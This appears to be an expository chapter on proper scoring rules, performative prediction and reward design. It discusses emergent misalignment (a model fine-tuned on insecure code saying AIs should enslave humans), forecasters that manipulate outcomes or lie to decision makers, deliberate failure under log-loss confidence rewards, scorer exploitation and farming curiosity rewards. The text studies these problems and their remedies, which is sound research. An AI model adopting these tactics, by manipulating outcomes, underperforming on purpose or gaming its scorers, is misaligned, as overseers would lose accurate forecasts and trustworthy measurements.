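Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. They called this effect emergent misalignment. When they changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code in the answers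 was the same. A natural explanation is that imitating a malicious assistant helps the model predict harmful code that nobody asked for, while imitating a helpful teacher helps it predict the same code when it is requested for a class.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they named subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect generally did not appear when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers also proved that when two networks start from the same weights, a small enough step of gradient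 descent towards the first network's outputs cannot move the second away from the first, even on unrelated inputs.

In both experiments, the model improved its score only by fitting its examples better, so neither is a case of gaming. The experiments also don't show anything like Azazel, who hides his aims and waits. But they do count against step 7 of the argument that a predictor has nothing to game, the claim that a network acquires only the tendencies that training rewarded. No example rewarded an answer about enslaving humans or a fondness for owls. The models had already been through other training, so we can't infer from the results how often pretraining alone has such side effects. The results do make it harder to rely on choosing good examples, because a developer who read every line of those numbers would have found nothing to remove.

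## Whether training rewards influence over outcomes

In the bank-run example, an exaggerated forecast of 97% has the lowest expected log loss. This matters for a trained network only if the training procedure rewards influence over events. Ordinary gradient descent does not, but some other common procedures do.

### The term that gradient descent drops

Let $u=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the logit of a network's forecast $p$, and let $f(p)$ again be the chance of a bank run once the forecast is public. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to the logit is

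$$\frac{dL}{du}=\underbrace{p-f(p)}_{\text{inaccuracy}}\;-\;\underbrace{f'(p)\,p(1-p)\,u}_{\text{influence}}.$$

This is the earlier slope with respect to $p$, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. Gradient descent on the first term moves the forecast towards the true chance, while gradient descent on the second moves the forecast in whichever direction makes the event easier to predict.

Training software never calculates the second term. It receives a forecast and an outcome, and it treats the outcome as a fixed label. If a run happened, the slope is $p-1$, and if none happened, it is $p$. Since runs happen with probability $f(p)$, the average slope is

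$$f(p)\,(p-1)+\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)\,p=p-f(p).$$

To include the influence term, the software would have to work out how a slightly different forecast would have changed the depositors' behaviour. A record of one forecast and one outcome doesn't contain that information.

For text that already exists, $f'$ is zero, so leaving the term out doesn't change the slope. If outcomes do respond to forecasts, the software uses only part of the slope.

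The two terms have different effects near the bank's upper fixed point. Suppose a network varies its report at random between 0.89 and 0.91. The chance of a run is 0.893 after the lower report and 0.906 after the higher one. Ordinary updates raise the first report and lower the second, so both move towards 0.90. But the average log loss is 0.339 nats after the lower report and 0.311 after the higher one, so a procedure that compared these losses would raise the network's reports past the accurate forecast.

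### Retraining on outcomes that forecasts helped to cause

Developers often retrain a forecasting model on recent data, which may include outcomes that its earlier forecasts affected. Perdomo and colleagues studied a simple version of this, in which developers publish forecasts, collect the outcomes, fit the model with the lowest loss on them and publish again. In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast $p$ for many similar banks. A share $f(p)$ of them suffer runs, so $f(p)$ is the forecast that best fits the new records, and the developers publish it in the next round.

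Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small error by the slope of $f$. The slope is 0.4 at the fixed point 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Errors therefore shrink near 0.1 and 0.9 and grow near 0.6, so the starting forecast determines where the process ends.

| Rounds of retraining | Forecast, starting at 0.55 | Forecast, starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
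| 10 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Nothing in this process rewards a model for causing bank runs. Each new model is the most accurate description of the data produced under the previous one. Yet nine banks in ten eventually suffer a run if the first forecast is 0.65, compared with one in ten if it is 0.55. A sampling error or an unusual year could shift the first forecast by that much. As the published forecast rises from 0.65, it is never more than 2.2 percentage points below the true chance of a run, so a routine accuracy check might not reveal a problem.

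A procedure that followed both terms of the slope in small steps would instead reach about 0.973 from any start above roughly 0.52, and about 0.055 from any lower start. It would raise a forecast of 0.55 until a bank run became likely, whereas retraining would lower the same forecast to 0.10. Retraining also corrects exaggerated forecasts. Successive rounds would lower a forecast of 0.973 to 0.937, then 0.921, and on towards 0.90.

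Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 70% or less is too low because the patient gets no extra care, and a forecast above 70% is much too high because the patient does. Hudson notes that gradient descent would make the forecast fluctuate around the threshold.

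Just below the threshold, an average step raises the logit in proportion to $0.9-0.7=0.2$. Just above it, an average step lowers the logit in proportion to $0.7-0.2=0.5$. These steps balance when the forecast is too low to trigger extra care about five-sevenths of the time, so 70% of these patients die. The forecasts are accurate on average, but giving all of these patients extra care would cut the death rate to 20%. A forecaster with the lowest possible expected loss would always report exactly 70%, and 90% of these patients would die.

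### Methods that lead to accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues studied procedures that take the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast. They proved that one of these, repeated retraining, reaches a fixed point from any starting forecast if the true distribution always changes by less than the report does. In the bank-run example, this condition fails around 0.6, and retraining converges only to a nearby stable point.

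Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that gradient descent converges to a fixed point if it starts close enough, takes small steps, and the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough there. With two outcomes, a change in the forecast must move the true probability by less than the forecast itself moves. With more outcomes, the limit can be much lower, because log loss penalises an error about a rare outcome far more than an equal error about a common one. In practice, developers train on single outcomes rather than known probabilities, but the researchers showed that the average update is the same. They warned that such training may still fail to converge, and that a network may pursue a different objective in new situations.

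Regret compares a forecaster's total score with that of a rival on the same outcomes. The rival knows the true chance after each forecast is published, but not what will happen. Under some continuity conditions, the forecaster's average regret falls to zero exactly when its average inaccuracy does. In the bank run, a forecaster who always says 0.90 has no regret, while one who always says 0.973 has a regret of about 0.018 nats per forecast.

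This result depends on scoring the rival on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. Some other research defines regret by scoring the rival on the outcomes its own reports would have produced. Under that definition, a forecaster who always reports 0.90 has a regret of 0.073 nats per forecast, because a rival who reported 0.973 would have made the outcomes more predictable. An algorithm designed to remove this kind of regret would learn to exploit its influence over outcomes.

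Competition can also weaken the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a simplified prediction market in which the outcome responds to the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. In equilibrium, the gap between a trader's forecast and the true probability is at most proportional to that trader's share of the capital. With log loss and two outcomes, a trader with 1% of the capital will forecast within about 0.22 percentage points of the true probability, even if that probability moves one for one with the market's forecast. A trader with most of the capital has almost the same incentives as a single forecaster, and in that case the market's forecast can be less accurate than those of its smallest traders. The theorem describes equilibria but doesn't prove that any exist.

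The bank's forecast can settle at 0.90 under all these methods. Oesterheld and colleagues still consider them safer than maximising the score, because the forecasts are honest and the choice among fixed points depends on accidents such as the starting value. Those accidents can also lead to a harmful fixed point, but they don't systematically favour events that are easy to predict.

### Methods that reward influence

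A training method can reward influence without calculating how people respond, just by comparing the scores that different reports later receive.

Policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, work this way. In the bank example, they would reinforce 0.91 over 0.89, and on average they would follow both terms of the slope. Q-learning, another reinforcement learning method, estimates the expected score of each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that with accurate estimates this leads to the performative optimum, which is 0.973 in the bank run. But if developers apply either method to questions whose outcomes are already on record, the reports can't affect the outcomes, so the influence term is zero.

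The incentive can also return when gradient descent is only part of the procedure. Developers choose many settings by trying several values and keeping the one with the best results. Suppose they have trained a network to report an honest forecast of 0.90, and now choose a multiplier for its logits before publication. With a multiplier of 1, the average log loss on live outcomes is 0.325 nats. With a multiplier of 1.6, the published forecast is 0.971 and the loss falls to 0.252. Choosing the setting with the lower loss would select the exaggerated forecast, even though gradient descent never rewarded the exaggeration.

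Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which concerns changes that a learning algorithm causes in its own data. They found that adding an outer layer of learning, which selects or adjusts the learners inside it, could reveal an incentive to cause such changes that ordinary training had left hidden. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong learners with this outer layer improved their results partly by changing which users they served. Q-learning also failed some of their tests. They addressed the problem by moving learners between environments, so that a learner would not usually benefit from the changes it had caused.

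Hudson adds that economic competition can have the same effect. If customers choose forecasting services by their past scores, a service that makes events more predictable will attract more customers. A single network might also come to influence outcomes if it learned to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. During training on historical data, this search would produce honest forecasts, because no forecast could change the past. Once people acted on the network's forecasts, it could find manipulative ones.

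In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company builds a machine that only minimises prediction error, and the characters argue over whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story also compares the machine's inner workings to a prediction market, where someone who has bet on an event can profit by making it happen. A reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, objects that a machine trained to predict need not model itself as part of the world. It might model banks, newspapers and depositors in great detail without recognising that a forecast printed in a newspaper is its own output.

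As the reply points out, a network can't deliberately choose 0.973 for its effect on depositors unless it represents that effect. An AI with a good model of the world might do so, but Oesterheld and colleagues describe how it could still be honest. It could adjust its forecast to match its beliefs, update those beliefs to account for the new forecast, and repeat. This process can settle only at a fixed point.

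A model can have a harmful influence without a concept of itself. Retraining moved the forecast from 0.65 to 0.90 even though the model didn't represent anyone's response to it, and developers selected the multiplier of 1.6 by comparing average losses. Knowing that a network has no concept of itself would therefore rule out deliberate manipulation, but not drift through retraining or selection by developers.

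### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

As a remedy, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed scoring oracles only on forecasts that nobody reads before the outcome is known. A random device hides a small share of the forecasts until then. Developers score the hidden forecasts and publish the rest unscored. The oracle gets no advance information about which forecasts will be hidden.

If hidden forecasts really have no effect on the outcome, the outcome has a fixed probability whenever the forecast is hidden. The theorem about log loss then applies again, so the forecaster does best to state that probability and gains nothing by influencing readers.

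Under this method, called counterfactual scoring, the forecast is about a world in which nobody reads it. A health ministry may want that from an epidemic warning, because the ministry wants to know what will happen if it doesn't react. Such a forecast is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after publication. In Chan's election example, a candidate who would have a 90% chance of winning without a forecast has only a 64.4% chance once a forecast of 90% is public. Counterfactual scoring would still reward the 90% forecast.

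Hiding forecasts also limits the data, since a device that hides 1% of forecasts lets developers score only one in every hundred. The outcome may still not be independent of a hidden forecast if the forecast leaks or a similar system publishes nearly the same one. Chan instead constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but he shows this only within his own model of how predictions influence events.

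### Forecasts for each possible response

A forecaster can instead predict what will happen under each response to the forecast. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified epidemic, in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one allows them. The forecaster can solve this by making two forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, which are both correct whichever policy the government chooses.

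The method works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response that the forecaster conditions on. If a forecast also frightens people into staying at home, it still affects infections under either policy. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice. Hudson raises a related difficulty with the example of someone choosing where to have lunch. Predictions about restaurants alone may still affect which dish the person orders.

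Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to lie, because the forecaster can influence which response people choose. In the intensive-care unit, an honest forecaster would predict a 90% chance of death without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected log loss would be 0.500 nats. If the forecaster falsely says that the chance of death with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds the care and the expected loss falls to 0.325 nats, because the outcome is more predictable without the care than with it. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody observes what would have happened with the care.

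Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent lying in general, even about the response that people actually choose. Suppose an event has a 50% chance under one policy and a 10% chance under another, and the government picks the second policy only if the forecaster reports its 10% chance as 15%. An honest forecaster then gets the first policy and an expected log loss of 0.693 nats, while one who reports 15% gets the second policy and an expected loss of 0.336. The proof uses an unusual decision rule like this one, which responds to a particular false report. It therefore shows that no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honesty with every possible decision maker, but not that lying lowers the expected loss with most real ones.

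Their first solution rewards the forecaster partly for the result the decision maker wants. It assumes the decision maker always chooses the action with the best predicted result. The score is the value of the actual result plus a small multiple of a strictly proper score. The multiple must be smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions, so that an easier prediction can never make up for a worse result.

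Suppose survival in the intensive-care unit is worth 1 and death 0. The expected value is 0.8 with extra care and 0.1 without it, a difference of 0.7, so multiplying the proper score by 0.5 keeps it small enough. If that score is 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecaster expects $0.8+0.5\times0.84=1.22$, while a forecaster whose lie leads the hospital to withhold extra care expects only $0.1+0.5\times0.91=0.555$. The proper score has to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out log loss in its usual form because it has no upper limit. The method also requires someone to state what each result is worth, which is difficult for many decisions.

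The second solution removes the part of the score that the forecaster can improve by making events predictable. An expected proper score consists of entropy and a penalty for inaccuracy, so Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the inaccuracy alone. Nobody knows the true chance, but several outcomes of the same forecast can provide an estimate. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, the estimate is

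$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the frequency of the event in $n$ cases that received the forecast $p$. The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat p$, and the estimate is right on average with as few as two cases.

In the bank run, the expected squared error is 0.061 for a forecast of 0.97 and 0.090 for a forecast of 0.90, so the usual score favours exaggeration. The new score favours the honest forecast of 0.90, because its inaccuracy is zero, compared with about 0.001 for 0.97. But the new score is equally perfect for 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, so it doesn't steer the forecaster towards the safest fixed point. The method also needs repeated, similar cases, which are scarce for unusual events. For log loss, no estimate of entropy from a fixed number of cases is right on average for every true chance, because the average of any such estimate is a polynomial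 in the true chance and entropy isn't.

Conditional forecasts also help with retraining. Boeken and colleagues show that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and every response has some chance of occurring, then fitting the conditional forecasts once gives the right answer and retraining doesn't change it. The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. In the hospital, giving every response some chance would also mean sometimes withholding care that doctors expected to save a life.

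### Making forecasters compete

Hudson shows how to remove the incentive to lie about the effects of actions without specifying the value of every outcome. Two or more forecasters predict the outcome of each action, and each receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the final scores always add up to zero. An action that leads to an outcome that is easier to predict raises all the forecasters' proper scores equally, so none of them gains an advantage.

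Suppose two forecasters both tell the intensive-care unit that extra care raises the risk of death to 95%. The hospital withholds care, and each forecaster scores zero because their predictions are identical. Now suppose one of them switches to the honest figure of 20%. The hospital uses the more favourable prediction for each action, so it provides the care. The honest forecaster's expected log loss is 0.50 nats and the other's is 2.41. Switching therefore raises the honest forecaster's expected score from zero to 1.91 nats, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

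Hudson proves that with this scoring and a suitable decision rule, the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium and the forecasts for that action are honest. The scores only weakly favour honesty about actions not taken, although a rival can exploit a large enough lie. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring of this form can work for every set of preferences. Developers would therefore have to build this scoring in deliberately. The decision maker can handle a large number of possible actions by comparing half of them with the other half and repeating, so about ten comparisons would be enough for a thousand actions.

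The two-term slope shows why competition works in training. Let a forecaster report $p$ and a rival report $r$ on the same event, and subtract the rival's log loss from the forecaster's. The slope of the difference with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{p-f}{p(1-p)}-f'\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{r}{1-r}\right),$$

where $f$ is the chance of the event and $f'$ is its response to the forecaster's report. If the rival is an identical copy that training holds fixed, the two logarithms cancel. What remains is the slope that ordinary training uses when it treats the outcome as a fixed label.

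Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. Training used log loss and included the effect of each prediction on the decision maker's choice. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker did better.

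A second experiment began with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as much as removing the influence term from the gradient. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and further. Hudson suggests that the differences rewarded the more accurate prediction for having its action chosen, which helped training get unstuck.

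The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson leaves unequal information for further work. The experiments allowed for small differences between forecasters, because each pair of predictions came from one network with parts randomly switched off. They did not include forecasters with separate sources of information or people whose responses had to be learned from real data.

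## Models that choose what they are scored on

When the event to forecast is fixed, a forecaster minimizes her expected log loss by reporting her true beliefs. If she can choose the event, she can also lower her loss by picking one that is easy to predict. Suppose she can forecast rain in either a coastal town, where the chance is 50%, or a desert town, where it is 1%. Forecasting the true probability gives an expected loss of 0.693 nats for the coast and 0.056 for the desert. Even if she wrongly reports 5% for the desert, her expected loss is only 0.081, far lower than that of a perfect forecast for the coast.

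Her expected loss is the entropy of the event plus the KL divergence, and the theorem shows only that forecasting the true probabilities minimizes the divergence. In the bank run, the forecaster reduced the entropy by changing the event. Here she reduces it by choosing which town to forecast, without affecting the weather. This is gaming, because the careless desert forecast gets a better score than the perfect coastal one despite being further from the true probabilities.

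A model pretrained on existing text can't choose what it is scored on, because the text determines every token it has to predict. The problem arises when developers score a model on something it has written itself.

### Confidence in one's own answer

Developers often want a model to answer a question and state how confident it is. The natural event to score is whether the answer is correct, but the model influences that event by choosing the answer. Suppose a model can be right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it tries its best and states a confidence of 60%, its expected log loss is 0.673 nats. If it leaves the answer blank and states a confidence of 0, which is just as honest, its loss is zero.

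With log loss, adding one point for a correct answer still leaves honest effort with an average score of $0.6-0.673=-0.073$, below the 0 for deliberate failure. If developers replace log loss with Brier's squared error, honest effort averages $0.6-0.24=0.36$, while deliberate failure still scores 0.

| Chance of being right | Average reward with log loss | Average reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
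| 0 (deliberate failure) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.225 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.311 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | −0.073 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.81 |

With the Brier penalty, an answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so a better answer always gets more. With log loss, the average reward falls as $p$ rises to about 0.27, then increases, becoming positive only above about 0.65. A model choosing between an answer with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 10% chance would therefore get a higher average reward for giving the worse answer.

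Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, derive the general condition. Let $\lambda$ be the bonus for a correct answer, and let $S(q,1)$ and $S(q,0)$ be the penalties for stating confidence $q$ when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The average reward for an honest model is

$$W(p)=\lambda p-\bigl[p\,S(p,1)+(1-p)\,S(p,0)\bigr],$$

and its slope is

$$W'(p)=\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr].$$

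The change in stated confidence does not affect the slope because an honest report is already the best one. A better answer never earns less if the bonus is at least as large as the bracket for every $p$. For the Brier penalty, the bracket is $1-2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For log loss, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

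No fixed bonus therefore works for every question under log loss. On a question that the model has a 1% chance of getting right, it scores better on average by failing deliberately unless the bonus exceeds 5.6 points. Developers could restrict the stated confidence to between 1% and 99%. The bracket would then never exceed $\ln 99$, and a bonus of 4.6 points would be enough, but the model could no longer honestly report probabilities outside that range.

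### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues tested the log-loss prediction on a toy task with five options, each with its own hidden probability. A model saw up to five past draws and had to name the next one and state its confidence. The prompt also allowed it to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. When trained with a one-point bonus and log loss, the model gave this answer almost every time, which resulted in zero accuracy and perfect measured calibration. When trained with the Brier penalty instead, the same model was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated.

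The formula predicts this result. With a 34.4% chance of success on every question, a model that made an honest effort would score an average of −0.30 under log loss and 0.12 under the Brier penalty.

The collapse didn't occur on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model trained with log loss was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the model trained with the Brier penalty. Deliberate failure would have scored higher on every question where the model's chance of being right was below about 65%, but the model didn't learn to do this. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The prompt may also have mattered, since only the toy task's prompt included a safe way to fail. And at a 60% chance of success, a slightly better answer still scores higher under log loss, so a model that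 improves in small steps moves away from deliberate failure.

The loophole also exists with the Brier penalty. When the researchers removed the bonus and trained a model on this penalty alone, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. They prevented this by applying the reward only to the text in which the model analysed and stated its confidence, not to the reasoning and answer before it. Accuracy then stayed at 62.0%, because training no longer pushed the model towards answers that were easy to judge.

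The combined reward worked well in the main experiments, which used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers, the average gap on HotpotQA between stated confidence and the share of right answers was 37 percentage points. Adding the Brier penalty reduced the gap to 3 points, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other question sets, the gap was still 21 points, compared with 46 without the penalty. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA gap only to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer.

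The guarantee assumes that somebody else chooses the question. If a model could choose between a question it had a 90% chance of answering correctly and one it had a 60% chance of answering correctly, its expected combined reward would be 0.81 for the first and 0.36 for the second. This would encourage it to choose easy questions, even if people needed answers to the hard ones.

### Naming the next token for a reward

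Some researchers now use reinforcement learning to train models on next-token prediction. The text still determines the right answer, but the model first writes out some reasoning. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the model then names what comes next and receives a reward of 1 if this matches the text and 0 otherwise.

This reward is improper in the same way as the linear score, so the best policy is again to always pick the most likely token. After "So long and thanks for", a model that always picks "all" gets an average reward of 0.44, while one that picks each word as often as it occurs there gets 0.33.

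The method also lets the model choose how many tokens to predict. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it matches the beginning of the true continuation and ends at the end of a token in that continuation. A correct two-token prediction earns the same reward as a correct one-token prediction, but it can be correct only if its first token is. Predicting more than one token therefore never raises the model's expected reward, and usually lowers it.

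Dong and colleagues argue that a fixed rule of this kind minimises the risk of reward hacking, because it has no learned rater for a model to mislead. This is an advantage, and a model that names the most likely token isn't gaming the rule if the aim is to get as many tokens right as possible. But a high reward is then weak evidence about the probabilities the model gives to other tokens. The developers also controlled which tokens counted. They used a smaller model to filter out positions where the next token was easy to predict, so the model in training couldn't improve its results by seeking out predictable text.

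"Reinforcement Pre-Training" reports results for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics and tested on 200 held-out samples. On the hardest tokens, the model predicted the right token 23.75% of the time, compared with 20.43% for the original model predicting without reasoning. On the easiest tokens, the figures were 45.11% and 41.60%. These gains are in accuracy, which the reward measures, and they don't show whether log loss improved.

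*RLP* (2025) describes a reward that keeps the logarithm. The model writes a thought and then assigns a probability to the actual next token. The reward is

$$\ln p(\text{token}\mid\text{context, thought})-\ln \bar p(\text{token}\mid\text{context}),$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the thought. At any one step the second term doesn't depend on the thought, so subtracting it leaves the incentives of log loss intact.

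The log-likelihood reward differs from the exact-match reward when a thought improves the predicted probabilities without changing the most likely word. Suppose a thought reveals whether the chance of "colour" is 0.9 or 0.6, and the two cases are equally common. Predicting "colour" is right 75% of the time with or without the thought, so the exact-match reward gives the thought no credit. But the thought lowers the average log loss from 0.562 nats to 0.499, and the log-likelihood reward credits it with the difference.

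The reward also depends on how accurate the model's predictions are without the thought. *RLP* includes no ordinary next-token loss in training, so its reward doesn't directly keep these unaided predictions accurate. If they got worse, the same thought could receive a higher reward. The reward for a single thought gives the model no incentive to make them worse, but the reward can rise without the final predictions improving.

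### Scoring a forecast through a second model

Using a separate scorer with fixed weights keeps the baseline from moving. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) describes a test of this kind, built from 1,363 equations in 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. An automatic rule decides where to cut each equation. The model under test sees the first part of the equation and 10,000 characters of the paper, then writes a forecast of the rest. A second model, the scorer, assigns probabilities to the true continuation, once with the forecast and once without. The forecast's value is the increase in log-likelihood per token.

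The model under test can't choose the hidden text, but it can write things that help the scorer without being forecasts. It could copy a useful passage from earlier in the paper, or write something that only prepares the scorer for the style of the equation. Ranard therefore compared the forecasts with several controls. One replaced the forecast with extra text from the paper of about the same length in characters, and another used three times as much. For the hardest control, Ranard fine-tuned the scorer to predict equations from context alone and tested it on papers outside the fine-tuning set. The table shows the results for forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, with Qwen3-8B as the scorer.

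| What the scorer had to work with | Gain per token over no forecast |
|---|---|
| Recent text, same length as a forecast | 0.096 |
| Recent text, three times as long | 0.164 |
| Context only, after fine-tuning | 0.200 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 |
| The hidden text itself | 0.569 |

The fine-tuned control covers only 220 of the 731 equations used for the other rows. On those 220, GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the control by 0.082, more than six standard errors, so they must carry some information about the particular equation. Forecasts by GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model, beat recent text of the same length but not the fine-tuned scorer, so their score could come from priming the scorer.

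These figures use a modified log-likelihood that caps each token's loss at 2 nats. Ranard introduced the cap because a few tokens often dominated the total. When a forecast matches an equation closely, the scorer assigns high probability to the match continuing, so a harmless difference such as $B+A$ instead of $A+B$ produces a large loss. Without the cap, GPT-5.5's gain over recent text of the same length falls from 0.201 to 0.134, and GPT-5.4 nano's falls from 0.108 to −0.048.

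The limit also makes the score improper. If a token has a 90% chance of coming next, an honest prediction has an average capped loss of 0.295 nats, but predicting the token with certainty lowers the average to 0.2 nats. A model trained on this score could gain by making the scorer overconfident.

Ranard ran no reinforcement learning, so the controls test only shortcuts that somebody thought of in advance. A model trained on the score might combine a real forecast with text that exploits the scorer, or find strange strings that raise the likelihood for no apparent reason. Still, likelihood may be harder to inflate than a language model judge's score. Ranard cites work on dialogue in which training with such a judge raised its scores but lowered the likelihood of what people said next.

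### When a reward for progress can be farmed

Another proposal, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on artificial curiosity in the 1990s, rewards an agent whenever its predictions improve. The agent can choose what to learn from, and supporters hoped that it could earn the reward only by learning. Mittal and Gupta (2026) work out when this is true in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it.

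They compute the reward on a fixed body of test data that the agent can neither choose nor alter, which they call a sealed audit. If $E_t$ is the loss on the audit after step $t$, the reward for that step is $E_{t-1}-E_t$. Added up over $T$ steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(E_{t-1}-E_t)=E_0-E_T.$$

For example, if the loss goes from 3.0 to 2.5, back up to 2.8 and then down to 2.4, the rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. They add up to 0.6, which is the overall improvement. With log loss, the total also has an upper limit, because $E_T$ can't fall below the entropy of the audit data. An agent therefore can't keep getting rewards by studying random noise.

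The result depends on penalizing the agent when its loss increases. If developers replace negative rewards with zero, the same sequence earns 0.9. An agent that moved back and forth between losses of 2.4 and 2.8 would then earn 0.4 in every cycle without making lasting progress. In Mittal and Gupta's test of such cycles, the rewards totaled 1.42 when negative values were excluded, while the audit loss rose slightly.

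The cancellation also fails if the agent earns its reward on material it selects. Suppose a small network can't be good at both French and German. It studies French until its loss on French falls from 3 to 2, then does the same with German and forgets its French. Each switch earns another point, because the reward never includes the rising loss on the language it is forgetting. In the experiments, progress was about 29 or 30 when measured on the agent's own material, but about 0.7 on the sealed audit.

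Mittal and Gupta also used the sealed-audit reward to choose training material from 32 families of grid puzzles, eight of which were pure noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent 50.4% of its training on noise, since noise always produces errors. With the sealed-audit reward, the share was 21.9%, a little below the 25% that random choice would give. Final accuracy was 33.8% with the prediction-error reward and 38.7% with the sealed-audit reward, which was only slightly better than the 37.6% from random choice.

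Any real audit uses a finite sample. Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between sample loss and true loss for any model that training could reach. The sample can overstate the starting model's loss by at most $\Delta$ and understate the final model's loss by at most $\Delta$, so the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, regardless of the number of steps. But a large network may be able to memorise the sample, which would make $\Delta$ too big for the bound to be useful. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on an audit of 24 examples, it appeared to improve by 2.39 nats while its loss on fresh data rose by 1.50.

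Hiding the examples doesn't solve this if the agent can query its score often enough. In one attack, a search program proposed changes and saw only the resulting audit score. After 8,000 queries about a sample of 200 examples, the apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24 nats, about twice the calculated limit of 1.64. The theorem still holds, because it requires $\Delta$ to cover every model the search can reach, and the calculated value did not. Rounding the scores, or releasing a score only once, reduced the excess to zero. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced it to 1.37. With at least 3,200 examples in the audit, the attack stayed below the limit in all 20 runs, even without these defences.

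## Rare contexts, unseen contexts and changing data

Developers usually choose the test text themselves, so a model can't lower its loss by picking easy material. But a low average loss can still hide large errors in some contexts. Added up context by context, the model's average excess loss is

$$\sum_c w(c)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_c\,\|\,x_c),$$

where $w(c)$ is the share of positions at which context $c$ occurs, $p_c$ is the true distribution of the next token there and $x_c$ is the model's prediction. Real training stops with this sum somewhat above zero, and the weights $w(c)$ then determine how much each error matters.

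### One token in a million

Suppose that one token in a million follows a question about combining two rarely used drugs, and that this token is "No" with probability 0.999. A model that gives "No" a probability of 0.5 has an excess loss of 0.685 nats there, which adds only 0.0000007 nats to the average loss. Now suppose that another context precedes 1% of all tokens, and that the model gives some word a probability of 0.50 there when its true probability is 0.51. This adds 0.000002 nats, about three times as much. A network that can fix only one of these errors lowers its loss more by fixing the second.

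A model with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats per token could have an excess of about 0.7 nats on 1.5% of tokens and none on the rest. The average alone doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in this way.

The weight on each context may also change when people start using the model. If a pharmacy uses it for questions about these drugs so often that the context occurs at one token in a hundred, the same error adds 0.007 nats to the average loss, 10,000 times as much as before. In general, the excess loss in use is at most the excess loss in training multiplied by the largest ratio of a context's frequency in use to its frequency in training.

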